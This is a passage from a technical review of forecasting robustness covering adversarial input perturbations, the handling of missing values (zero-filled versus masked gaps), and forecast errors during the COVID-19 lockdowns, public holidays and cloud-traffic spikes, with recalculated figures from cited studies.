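Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A ρ of 1 means the rankings agree, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The reported value is ρ = −0.544, with a p-value of 0.011.

Dividing degradation by clean error can by itself produce a negative correlation, so the models are ranked here by mean absolute degradation instead. Zhao and colleagues report the correlation in the first row of the table below. The other rows are recalculated from the published results.

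| Measure of robustness | Σd² | Correlation with clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median relative degradation | 2,378 | −0.544 |
| Mean degradation ratio | 2,282 | −0.48 |
| Mean absolute degradation | 1,474 | 0.04 |

The negative correlation almost holds with means instead of medians, but it disappears when degradation is calculated as a difference instead of a ratio. Without the three foundation models, the correlation with absolute degradation is 0.21, compared with the −0.509 that Zhao and colleagues report for relative degradation.

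The electricity dataset also shows how strongly the ratio depends on its denominator, the clean error. TimesFM's ratio there is 2,090, the highest in the study, compared with 334 on the seven-channel transformer dataset ETTh1. The ratio is higher on electricity because TimesFM's clean error there is very low, about 0.10. Its fault-time error was lower on electricity (214) than on ETTh1 (234). Zhao and colleagues instead attribute such extreme ratios to the electricity dataset's 321 closely related channels.

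Another problem is that the median barely reflects how bad the severe failures are. Half of the 120 configurations use the mild modes and half use the severe ones, so the median over all of them falls near the boundary between the two groups. The last-value rule, for example, ranks as the fourth most robust model even though it has the fourth-highest mean fault-time error.

Zhao and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They report both absolute and relative measures, and they prefer the median because, they say, a handful of extreme configurations dominate the mean. But 884 of the 2,500 results are tenfold failures, which is far more than a handful. They also argue that clean accuracy does not predict robustness under either ranking.

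Clean and fault-time error are almost uncorrelated in Modes III and IV. The paper reports correlations of 0.03 and 0.06, which agree with the recalculated 0.04. Its stronger claim, that the clean ranking tends to put the most fragile models first and can be worse than choosing at random, depends on measuring degradation as a ratio. Foundation models do poorly by either measure, because their absolute degradation is also the largest in the study.

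### Searching for the worst small change

TS-Fault optimises the position of a fault but not its exact values. An adversarial perturbation is the extreme case. It is a change to the input found by searching for the values that most distort the forecast, while keeping each change below a limit.

A linear forecaster shows what such a search can achieve. Suppose one forecast step is Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ are the readings and wᵢ their weights, and each reading may change by at most ε. The worst change raises every reading with a positive weight by ε and lowers every reading with a negative weight by ε, which moves the forecast by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Random changes of size ε partly cancel, so they typically shift the forecast by ε · √(Σwᵢ²). The table compares two rules for the town's 168-hour window.

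| Rule | Worst shift, all readings within ±ε | Typical shift from random changes of ±ε | Shift from one spike of size a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one past reading | ε | ε | a if it hits that reading, otherwise 0 |
| Average all 168 readings | ε | 0.08ε | 0.006a |

The copying and averaging rules are equally sensitive in a worst-case search, but random noise does about 13 times as much harm to the copying rule as to the averaging rule, and a badly placed spike does 168 times as much. Robustness to the worst small change is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles an ordinary fault.

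In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful changes to the inputs of six foundation models on eight datasets. Four of the models allow a search that follows gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each input value would alter the forecast. This search raised TimesFM's error to between 16 and 50 times its clean value, depending on the dataset. For Moirai, UniTS and TimeMoE, the increase was at most 1.7 times the clean error. The search could also steer forecasts towards a chosen shape, such as a reversed trend, and it changed whole forecasts more easily than short sections.

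Zhang and colleagues warn that their relative measure can exaggerate the harm when clean error is very low, but that does not explain the largest result, a 50-fold increase in TimesFM's error on solar-power data. Its clean error there was 36% of the average value, so the increase left its forecast wrong by about 18 times the average.

The changes were also not always small. Each reading could change by up to 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input, which for standardised data is a quarter to one standard deviation. Variance is in squared units, so without standardisation the limit depends on the unit of measurement. For the town, whose standard deviation is 10 MW, the limit would be 25 to 100 MW per reading.

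Zhang and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, so their results do not show how much of the harm came from the search. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, with changes of 2% of each dataset's mean. The table gives the MSE for three of their models.

| Model and data | Clean | Random noise | Searched change |
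|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| TimeGPT, ETTh1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 as a forecaster, road traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| TimesNet, exchange rates | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.062 |

On exchange rates, the searched change raised TimeGPT's error more than four times as much as random noise did. On ETTh1, neither had much effect. For TimesNet, random noise raised the error slightly more than the searched change did. This is possible because Liu and colleagues searched for inputs that would make the forecast resemble random noise, rather than inputs that would cause the largest error. *SIFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods, also reports that learned changes moved the forecasts of a fine-tuned UniTS much further than random noise of the same magnitude did.

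Random noise can still do considerable harm. *EIDOS* (2026), which presents a foundation model of that name, reports that noise of 0.8 standard deviations raised Chronos-2's normalised CRPS on the GIFT-Eval benchmark by about half, from 0.48 to 0.72. Noise of that size is within the range that Zhang and colleagues allowed on standardised data. The models and error measures differ, so the contrast with TimesFM's 50-fold increase is only rough.

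The worst case sets an upper bound on the damage from any fault within the same limits, but a search may not find it. A search can only show that a model is at least as sensitive as the worst change found. On weather data, the gradient search raised TimeMoE's error by 4%, whereas a trial-and-error search that used only the model's outputs raised it by 41%. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) likewise reports that a search without access to the model caused at least 33% more error than a gradient search with small steps. The study also derives how the error from an adversarial change depends on the parameters of one type of forecaster, which is more informative about that forecaster's sensitivity than a failed search.

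Even an exact bound would hold only for changes up to a set size. A bound computed for changes of at most one standard deviation per reading does not cover the town's false reading of 550 MW or a run of zeros five standard deviations below the mean. It does cover small sensor errors, but a real sensor is unlikely to produce the precise combination of errors that a search finds.

Two findings by Zhang and colleagues are more relevant to ordinary faults. Forecasts were consistently most sensitive to the readings nearest the forecast origin, although this sensitivity was measured with gradients, which describe tiny changes, and a large spike may act differently. Longer windows improved accuracy on clean input but gave the search more readings to change. When the gradient search could change half of the readings, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 steps increased the error more than sevenfold.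 A longer window could instead reduce the error from a single faulty reading, because it gives the model more undamaged cycles to draw on.

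## Gaps filled with zeros and gaps marked as missing

When a reading doesn't arrive, the database may store a zero or a missing-value marker. This choice can lead to very different forecasts, and experiments on "missing values" differ in which one they use.

### Three meanings of zero

A stored zero can be a true value, a false reading from a broken sensor, or the default that the software writes when it receives nothing. Sometimes you can tell which from the rest of the series. The town's load never comes near zero, so a zero there means a fault or a blackout.

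Zero-filled gaps are harder to detect in solar power data, because about half of all readings really are zero. Narajewski, Kley-Holsteg and Ziel (2021), in *tsrobprep*, show a German record in which every quarter-hour of 7 February 2015 is zero, which is impossible even on a very cloudy day. Their software can treat zeros as missing only when they fill a whole day. This rule detects the lost day without marking nights as missing, but it would not detect an outage from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. The software also flagged a sudden daytime drop in the same data as an error, although a partial solar eclipse caused it.

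### Filling before or after standardisation

"Zero imputation" can mean filling gaps with zeros either before or after standardising the series, and the order changes what the zeros represent. Suppose a series has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 in the training data. Filling before standardising inserts a drop to zero in the original units, which becomes (0 − 100)/10 = −10 after standardising. Filling after standardising inserts the training mean, because a standardised value of 0 corresponds to 100 in the original units.

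Whether gaps are filled with zeros before or after standardisation can dominate the result of a test. Suppose a linear model's weights on the missing readings add up to 0.3, those readings would have averaged 105, and the mean used for standardisation is 100. Filling before standardisation lowers the forecast by 0.3 × 105 = 31.5. Filling afterwards lowers it by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, because a standardised zero represents the mean. The first shift adds 441 times as much squared error as the second.

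The two fillers are μ/σ standard deviations apart, which is 10 in this example. For a spare part that sells one unit a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2, they are only half a standard deviation apart, so it hardly matters whether the gaps are filled before or after normalisation. With instance normalisation, filling first also distorts the window's mean and standard deviation.

Published tests use several conventions for filling gaps. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) states that its filler corresponds to a raw zero reading, so filling a gap inserts a large fall into the series. *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019) rescales speeds to between 0 and 1, so zero stands for the lowest speed in the data rather than the average. *Benchmark time series data sets for PyTorch* (2022) describes torchtime, a data package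 that offers zero filling and mean filling as separate options, though the two are identical on data that are already standardised.

### How models mark a gap

The value used to fill a gap can affect a model through the scaling statistics, the network's input and, during training, the loss, so masking has to handle all three.

The loss is the simplest place to handle missing readings. Let m(t) be 1 where a reading exists and 0 where it is missing, and let ℓ(t) be the error at step t. Training minimises Σ m(t)ℓ(t) / Σ m(t), so the network never learns to predict the filler values. Filler values in the input window still need a separate flag to mark them as missing.

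DeepAR is recurrent, so it needs a value at every step to update its hidden state. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020) reports that DeepAR fills each missing step with a value from its own current parameters, adds an indicator that the value was missing, and leaves the step out of the loss. During a long gap, DeepAR is in effect forecasting step by step before it reaches the forecast origin, so its errors can accumulate during the gap too.

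The foundation model *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) works on patches of 32 steps. Each patch enters the network as 96 numbers: 32 standardised values, 32 positions within the patch and 32 flags that mark whether each value exists. Missing values are filled with zeros, but the flags mark them as missing, and t0 excludes them from the mean and standard deviation. Its encoder is adapted from Chronos-2, which treats marked gaps in much the same way.

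TiRex, a foundation model built on recurrent blocks, introduced a training method that blanks runs of consecutive patches so that the model learns to continue the series across them. t0 uses the same method with runs of 1 to 16 patches (up to 512 steps). To make a forecast, it appends the horizon to the window as blank patches. A marked gap just before the forecast origin therefore resembles a longer horizon, which t0's training covered.

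Setting a token's attention score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, which excludes it from the calculation. This works for a patch with no readings, but excluding a partly observed patch would also discard its valid readings. That patch has to stay, so the network must handle a mixture of values, fillers and flags.

Scattered gaps produce many patches that mix observed and missing values. If 10% of readings are missing at random positions, only 0.9³² ≈ 3% of 32-step patches are complete. With the 16-step patches of Chronos-2, 19% are complete. By contrast, a single outage covering 10% of a 1,024-step window affects at most 5 of its 32 patches.

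### Removing up to three quarters of the input

Meyer and colleagues measured how much accuracy three foundation models lose to gaps marked as missing. They used 12 datasets from the GIFT-Eval benchmark, sampled at intervals from 15 minutes to a month, and removed 10% to 75% of each input window, either at random or in contiguous blocks that imitate sensor outages. All three models received identical gaps, and each model's score was its CRPS divided by its CRPS on the unmodified window. The table gives the geometric mean of this ratio over the 12 datasets for t0-alpha (the smaller of the two released t0 models) and its two competitors.

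| Share removed | Pattern | t0-alpha | Chronos-2 | TiRex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Scattered | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 10% | Blocks | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 25% | Scattered | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 25% | Blocks | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 50% | Scattered | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| 50% | Blocks | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 75% | Scattered | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| 75% | Blocks | 1.42 | 1.22 | 1.36 |

These are small losses for so much missing data. Chronos-2 had the smallest loss, or tied for the smallest, in seven of the eight conditions. Part of its advantage comes from the test set-up, in which it forecast all the series in a dataset together and could use readings from one series where another had a gap.

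Scattered gaps reduced accuracy more than blocks did for every model at every rate, which surprised Meyer and colleagues. They attribute this to scattered gaps affecting every patch, while blocks leave most patches intact. The position of the gaps may also contribute. When 10% of readings are missing at scattered points, the last reading before the forecast origin is missing in one window out of ten. A single 100-step block placed at random in a 1,000-step window removes that reading in only about one window out of 900. The published averages can't separate the two explanations.

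Errors rose far more on one dataset, a daily record of COVID-19 deaths, than on the rest. With 75% of its readings removed at scattered points, t0-alpha's error was 6.5 times its error on the intact input, TiRex's 5.7 times and Chronos-2's 4.4 times. Meyer and colleagues say that too little history remained to base a forecast on, but it probably matters more which readings remained. In a separate test, t0-alpha's error on this dataset fell by 22% when it received only the latest 64 of 182 readings. Removing 75% leaves about 45, which is not many fewer, but they are spread over six months and include few of the most recent days.

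This dataset also strongly affects the averages. Without it, the ratios for 75% scattered loss, calculated from the published figures, would be about 1.37 for t0-alpha, 1.13 for Chronos-2 and 1.33 for TiRex. The dataset might therefore account for much of the difference between scattered gaps and blocks at 75% loss.

The baseline also contains some gaps and zeros, because one of the 12 datasets has gaps of its own and another records car-part sales, which include long runs of genuine zeros.

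The experiment measures how much losing information harms forecasts when the missing values are marked as missing in the model's input. It provides no evidence that these models tolerate zeros that a database stores in place of missing values, because the models would have received those zeros as valid readings.

### The same gap as zeros and as missing values

Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues use DeepAR to forecast attendance at Amazon warehouses, measured as hours worked divided by hours scheduled. An incident closed one warehouse for a week, which appeared in the data as a run of zeros. The forecast's mean absolute error was 0.19 with the zeros left in and 0.04 when a filter replaced them with missing values.

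These zeros were correct, since nobody worked that week, but they were irrelevant to attendance after the building reopened. Marking a true value as missing can therefore be the right choice. But this comparison is only one example. The system also retrains its model every week, so the zeros may have harmed the trained parameters as well as the input, and these effects cannot be separated by comparing the two errors.

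Other comparisons leave out one of the options. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) gives language models the same scattered gaps unfilled, as the word "None" and as interpolated values, but not as zeros. *MOMENT* (2024) compares zeros with a special mask token on two datasets, but for filling gaps rather than forecasting. It credits the token with letting its foundation model reconstruct series without further training. None of these studies tests one forecasting model on the same gap represented as zeros, interpolated values and a mask, with everything else unchanged.

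### Zeros in traffic data

Zeros have been used to mark missing readings longest in road-traffic forecasting. METR-LA, a standard dataset, contains four months of readings from 207 sensors on highways in Los Angeles County. *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (2022) notes that missing values in METR-LA appear as zeros, and divides speeds by the highest speed in the training data so that these zeros stay zero. *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* reports that 8.11% of values are missing in METR-LA and 0.003% in PEMS-BAY, a similar dataset. Good accuracy on PEMS-BAY is therefore almost no evidence that a model handles gaps well.

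Many traffic models leave zeros out of training or scoring. *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (2026) sets m(t) to 0 in its loss wherever the target is zero. *GAS-PFN* (2026) skips zero targets in scoring, and checks for them only after converting values back to their original units. On standardised data, the same check would discard readings exactly at the mean and keep the missing ones.

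For speeds, this rule discards little valid data, since a five-minute average of exactly zero is rare on a working highway. For vehicle counts, it can also discard true zeros from quiet nights, in which case training does not penalize the model for predicting traffic on an empty road.

Zeros left out of the loss still appear in the input windows. A network trained on METR-LA has seen many of them and may have learned to ignore them, since a speed of zero is far from ordinary readings and can mark a missing value. A foundation model applied zero-shot has had no chance to learn this for that dataset. In solar data, zeros would be ambiguous for any model, because real output is also zero at night.

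*A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* overwrites the entire input history of a fraction of the sensors with raw zeros, using the same sensors throughout the test set. This imitates dead sensors whose neighbours still work, so a model can compensate by using nearby roads. The town has only one load series, so its model has no such substitute. Real outages also produce constant non-zero readings and abnormally high ones, which a check for zeros would miss.

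### Better fillers

If a model does not accept missing values, the operator has to choose what to fill the gaps with. Narajewski and colleagues removed blocks of readings from a year of British electricity load data and compared ten ways of restoring them. The table gives the average error, in megawatts, of the values restored by five of these methods.

| Filler | 10% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|
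| Regression on seasonal patterns and nearby readings | 631 | 828 |
| Interpolation after removing the seasonal pattern | 880 | 1,317 |
| Interpolation between neighbours | 2,720 | 3,574 |
| Last reading before the gap | 5,268 | 6,000 |
| Median of the series | 6,163 | 6,119 |

Filling a gap with physical zeros (0 MW) would produce an error equal to the whole load, roughly 30,000 MW in Great Britain. Even the crudest filling method in the table has an error several times smaller.

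In *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?*, Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on 33 datasets. They removed 50% or 70% of the readings at random, or two or four whole days, from each four-week window. TabPFN-TS, a foundation model that predicts values from their time stamps, had an average error of 0.293 in standardised units, compared with 0.506 for linear interpolation. Several networks trained on the individual datasets did worse than interpolation, including TimesNet at 0.677.

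Both comparisons score the filled values rather than a forecast made from them. *Task-oriented Time Series Imputation Evaluation via Generalized Representers* (2024) constructs an example in which more accurate filled values came with a worse forecast. In one version of a series, the filled values had an MSE of 0.104 and the resulting forecast had an MSE of 0.114. In another, the MSEs were 0.058 and 0.140. However, the first version kept every fourth reading and the second kept only every sixth, so the example does not compare two ways of filling the same gap.

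Filling gaps well and masking them may lead to about equally accurate forecasts. *Investigating a Model-Agnostic and Imputation-Free Approach for Irregularly-Sampled Multivariate Time-Series Modeling* (2025) compares a method that uses only the observed readings with established forecasting models that receive input with the gaps filled. The paper reports that the method's accuracy was comparable to that of the best of these models with 60% of readings missing at random, or 70% missing in a periodic pattern.

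Many methods for filling gaps also need readings from after the gap. The forecasting package in *NeuralProphet* (2021) draws a straight line between the known values on either side of a short gap, then uses a centred rolling average for what remains of a longer one. If the gap reaches the forecast origin, no later reading exists, so the operator has to repeat the last reading, copy a value from an earlier seasonal cycle or use a model's prediction.

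### Gaps at the forecast origin

A gap that ends at the forecast origin lengthens the forecast horizon. If the last g readings are missing, predicting h steps ahead means predicting h + g steps beyond the last known value. A six-hour outage just before midnight turns the town's one-hour forecast into a seven-hour forecast, even if the missing readings are marked.

Wen, Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *Wind energy forecasting with missing values within a fully conditional specification framework*, used seven years of simulated hourly output from wind farms in South Carolina to forecast one to six hours ahead from the last six readings. With complete data, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) had a root mean squared error of 14.6% of capacity one hour ahead, 18.9% two hours ahead and 27.6% six hours ahead. Even if the model knows exactly what is missing, a one-hour forecast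 without the latest reading is in effect a two-hour forecast, so its error should rise by about 29%. Losing the latest five readings should likewise raise it by about 89%.

They also removed readings from both the training and the test data. The table gives the one-hour errors as a percentage of capacity.

| Missing readings | Repeat latest reading | Forest, mean filler | Forest, regression filler | DeepAR |
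|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, scattered | 16.8 | 17.7 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| 600 blocks of 5 to 30 hours | 15.8 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| Latest reading | 15.8 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 15.8 |

In the last row, filling with the mean made the forest less accurate than repeating a reading. A zero inserted after standardisation also represents the mean, so even this milder kind of zero filling can noticeably reduce accuracy near the forecast origin. With scattered gaps, mean filling raised the error by 21% one hour ahead but by only 2% six hours ahead, where the latest readings matter less.

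The errors in the last row are surprisingly low. If every window had lost its latest reading, they should have been near the two-hour error of 18.9%. The row probably includes many windows that kept that reading, so its errors would understate the effect of losing it.

Blocks again did less harm than scattered gaps, but for a different reason than in the t0 experiment. When scattered gaps remove 20% of readings, only 0.8⁶ = 26% of six-hour windows are complete. The 600 blocks remove nearly as many readings but damage only about 7% of the windows whose target survives. In the t0 experiment, every window lost the same share of its readings, so the two results do not confirm each other.

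In all three conditions, DeepAR did worse than the forest with regression filling, even though DeepAR has built-in handling of missing values. Wen and colleagues see this as a weakness of that handling. But they report no DeepAR result on complete data, so the model may have been less accurate on this series even without gaps.

Their own method treats the future value as another missing reading and fills all the gaps together, drawing several plausible sets of values instead of one. With 20% of readings missing at scattered points, its one-hour CRPS was 6.9% of capacity, the same as a reference model with complete data, while a neural network with mean filling scored 9.2%. Filling a gap with a single value ignores the uncertainty about the missing reading, so the forecast distribution tends to be too narrow.

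### Outages that coincide with stress

Most gap experiments remove readings without regard to their values. Wen and colleagues state this as an assumption and give examples that violate it, such as a sensor that fails whenever power falls below a threshold, or a link that fails when the wind blows from a certain direction. A long outage can still be random in this sense if its timing is unrelated to the series. *ST-GIN* (2023) uses the term differently, calling gaps "non-random" when they remove whole traffic sensors, even though the software picks those sensors at random.

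Suppose a storm raises the town's load by 20 MW on Sunday evening and also cuts the meter's link from six o'clock to midnight. Even with the gap marked as missing, the input window contains a normal week with no trace of the storm. If the extra load lasts into Monday, the forecast starts 20 MW too low. The same gap on a calm Sunday might barely affect the forecast, because the model can infer that evening's ordinary load from the previous six evenings.

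A test that places gaps at random mostly measures how a model handles gaps in calm periods. Among the experiments on injected faults, the regime-change mode of TS-Fault comes closest to simulating a real change, such as a storm, but it keeps the original future as the target, so it cannot measure the forecast error caused by missing a real change.

If outages and high loads often occurred together in the training data, a network with missing-value flags could learn to treat a gap as a warning of high load. But the random blanking used to train t0 teaches it that a gap carries no information about the values around it.

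A storm can also cut the power while the meter keeps working. The zeros are then correct readings, and marking them as missing would make the model forecast normal demand for a town that still has no electricity.

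## Evidence from real disruptions and recorded anomalies

Some studies use real disruptions, such as the COVID-19 lockdowns, public holidays and surges in cloud-computing traffic, instead of injected faults whose size and position the researcher chooses. The readings in these records are mostly correct, so they provide more evidence about how models handle real events, which a model should sometimes follow, than about how they handle faulty meters.

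### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

The lockdowns disrupted the weekly cycle of electricity demand for several months, and the right response for a forecasting model changed during that time. On the first day of a lockdown, the input window contains only normal readings, so no model can predict the drop from the window alone. A few weeks later, both the window and the period being forecast are abnormal, and the model should follow the recent readings. Once restrictions ease and demand recovers, following the lockdown readings becomes a mistake.

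In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured forecast errors on French national load. Their main model is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up separate effects of the weekday, the time of year, the temperature, and the load one day and one week earlier. It is not a neural network, but it also applies relationships learned from old data to recent readings. The training data ended in August 2019. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual load.

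| Method | 1 Sep to 15 Mar | 16 Mar to 15 Apr | 16 Apr to 7 Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM without updates | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| GAM adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| GAM with continuously updated weights | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, with a break at the lockdown date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

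The GAM without updates kept forecasting too much demand, even from the second week of the lockdown, when both past loads in its input came from the lockdown itself. It was still applying the weekly pattern it had learned before the lockdown. With businesses closed, weekday load curves took on the shape of a Saturday's, and the usual jump from Sunday to Monday shrank. When Obst and colleagues retrained the model on lockdown data, the weights on the previous day's load fell for working days, most of all for Monday, and rose for Saturday.

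Suppose a model has learned that the town's Monday load is 25% above Sunday's, but during a lockdown it is only 5% above. Even with a correct meter reading for Sunday, the model's forecast for Monday will be 19% too high.

Treating every day as a Saturday worked worse than making no adjustment, because it forecast too little demand. Adding this forecast to a combination of others, most of which were too high, lowered the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54% in the first month but raised it from 1.44% to 1.49% in the second period.

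Updating the GAM continuously with a Kalman filter worked better. The filter revised the weight on each of the GAM's effects as new data arrived. It adapted faster when the researchers specified a break on 16 March, which allowed the weights to change abruptly on that date. A utility could have done the same, because this information was public at the time.

Neural network forecasts also became less accurate in New York City. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) compares day-ahead forecasts from models that use the calendar, the weather and previous loads. The neural network's MAPE rose from 3.10% between 1 January and 21 March to 8.63% from then until the end of June. A random forest's error rose from 2.84% to 8.20%.

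Updating these models on new observations made almost no difference. The network's error became 8.73%, and the random forest's stayed at 8.20%, which suggests that the update barely changed the forest. The French results show that updating can work, so the method probably matters a great deal. Adding location data from mobile phones helped more, reducing the network's error to 5.25%. These data measure how much people move, so they provide evidence about the cause of the change that is missing from past load.

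### When the lockdown became the history

Italy's lockdown began a week before France's, so Obst and colleagues also adjusted the French model using changes estimated from Italian data. On the first two days, in March, this reduced the root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) from 3,005 to 1,984 MW. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by May the adjustment was misleading. In the second period, the adjusted model's error was 6.09%, about twice that of the GAM without updates.

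*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes a model that carried the low level of French load during the spring 2020 lockdowns forward as a constant. How long the drop would last could not be determined from the load data alone. Load soon returned almost to its earlier level, so the errors accumulated over the forecast horizon. Adding a variable that marked lockdown weeks reduced the average error in France, but another model in the comparison remained more accurate.

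The further back a model looks, the longer abnormal readings remain a problem. In the New York study's estimates for seven US electricity markets, peak demand was on average 8.1% below normal in April 2020, 7.9% in May and 3.0% in June. A model with a one-week window would have had mostly normal input again by late summer. A model that also looks back one year would have the lockdown in its input again in spring 2021. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) gives two reasons why forecasting was still difficult months later: the disruption of this yearly pattern, and the fact that nobody knew which new habits, such as working from home, would persist.

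*The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) reports that errors in day-ahead demand forecasts rose in both Florida and New York after the stay-at-home orders, then fell back in New York but not in Florida.

### Public holidays

A public holiday interrupts the ordinary week much more briefly. Arora and Taylor (2018), in *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days*, fitted models to French load from 2001 to 2008 and tested them on 2009. They identified 24 special days in the test year, of which 13 were holidays or similar dates and 11 were neighbouring days with unusual load.

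The basic model is a seasonal model related to ARIMA that treats special days like any other day. The adapted version uses a rule to find the most recent comparable special day and uses that day's load in its forecast. For Friday 22 May 2009, the day after Ascension, the rule selects Friday 18 May 2007, also the day after Ascension. The table gives the MAPE over the 24 special days.

| Method | 1–3 hours ahead | 22–24 hours ahead |
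|---|---|---|
| Basic model, ignoring holidays | 1.13% | 7.29% |
| The same model with the holiday rule | 0.53% | 3.22% |
| Neural network with the holiday rule | 1.36% | 6.69% |
| Copy the most recent Sunday | 11.66% | 11.71% |

The holiday rule more than halved the basic model's error at both horizons. Copying a Sunday gave a poor result, similar to the Saturday result in the lockdown. Holidays have lower load than working days, but each has its own daily curve, and many neighbouring days are closer to normal than to a Sunday.

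These errors mainly measure how well a model forecasts the special day itself. The days after a holiday, when the holiday lies in the input window, matter more here. Arora and Taylor warn that ignoring holidays causes large errors on nearby normal days too. Their averages combine six days that follow a holiday with the other special days, so the size of the after-effect remains unclear.

Their data do show why the next day is difficult. Labour Day 2008 fell on a Thursday, and the load on the following Friday was well above the holiday's but noticeably below normal. Copying the previous day would therefore have produced too low a forecast, and copying the previous Friday too high a one. Copying a holiday normally hurts the weekly seasonal-naive rule, but it would have helped a week after Labour Day, because that day was Victory Day, another public holiday.

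An error on the day after a holiday can therefore have two causes. Demand is different because many people take that day off, and the holiday's readings in the input window may also distort the forecast. An experimenter could separate the two by replacing the holiday in the window with an ordinary day, forecasting again, and scoring both forecasts against the recorded load. This paired test would use a real break, but the replacement day would be an estimate.

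Modellers disagree about how long a holiday affects electric load. *Regularization methods for the short-term forecasting of the Italian electric load* (2021) treats two days on either side of a national holiday as affected, while *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016) extends the effect by only six hours in each direction. Both are modelling choices and don't measure forecast error.

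Clock changes need similar care, because they move the daily routine by an hour relative to the sun and to any record kept in a fixed time zone. For a few weeks around each change, Arora and Taylor's model uses data from 53 weeks earlier instead of 52, presumably so that both dates fall on the same side of the change. This avoids copying a load curve that is shifted by an hour.

### Errors on anomalous targets

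Average scores can hide how models perform on unusual observations. In *ModelRadar*, Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) compared 24 forecasting methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series and scored normal and anomalous observations separately. They called an observation anomalous if it fell outside the seasonal-naive rule's 99% prediction interval, the range that should contain 99 out of 100 outcomes.

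N-HiTS, the neural network that did badly after training on contaminated data in SynTSBench, was the most accurate method on normal observations. All methods had much larger errors on anomalous observations, but several did better than N-HiTS there, including the classical methods ETS (a family of exponential smoothing models) and Theta (which combines exponential smoothing with a long-term trend), and another neural network, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT).

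Cerqueira and colleagues describe ETS and Theta as more robust to anomalies, but the anomalies in this comparison are the values that the models had to predict, and the input window before them may be completely normal. The comparison therefore measures forecast error in anomalous months and does not test how much an anomalous input value changes the forecast for a normal month.

A model can do well on real disruptions and badly on false readings, or the reverse. For example, putting a large weight on the latest reading helps a model follow a lasting rise in sales, but if that reading is false, much of the error carries into the forecast.

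The definition of an anomaly also affects the ranking. An observation can fall outside the seasonal-naive interval because of a single unusual month, a lasting change in level or a trend that has steepened. ETS and Theta can both model a trend, so part of their advantage may come from months that count as anomalous only because the seasonal-naive forecast repeats last year's values. Scoring isolated outliers and lasting changes separately would test this explanation.

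### Recurring spikes in cloud computing

In cloud computing, a spike is often part of the normal pattern, because scheduled jobs can start at the same time every day, and the operator needs enough servers ready for them. Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, tested six foundation models on requests to Huawei's cloud service. The four datasets contain 30 days of readings at five-minute intervals, with strong daily cycles and large spikes.

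The models received 520 readings and forecast 30, 96 or 336 steps. Toner and colleagues compared them with a daily seasonal-naive rule and a linear model that they refitted every 200 steps. The table gives the MASE for the 96-step forecasts, which cover eight hours.

| Model | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal-naive | 1.875 | 1.398 | 1.179 | 1.299 |
| Linear | 1.994 | 1.550 | 1.153 | 1.578 |
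| VisionTS | 1.966 | 1.711 | 1.431 | 1.424 |
| TTM | 2.275 | 2.396 | 1.943 | 2.369 |
| Moirai (small) | 2.656 | 3.642 | 2.682 | 2.605 |
| Chronos (tiny) | 5.622 | 4.342 | 2.806 | 2.852 |
| TimesFM | 5.754 | 5.057 | 3.466 | 2.667 |
| Mamba4Cast | 5.618 | 6.718 | 3.994 | 3.917 |

The seasonal-naive rule beat every foundation model on all four datasets at all three horizons. Toner and colleagues say the linear model did too, but in their results VisionTS beat it in five of the 12 comparisons. VisionTS, which reuses a network trained on images, succeeded largely by copying past values. On D1, its forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 with those of the seasonal-naive rule.

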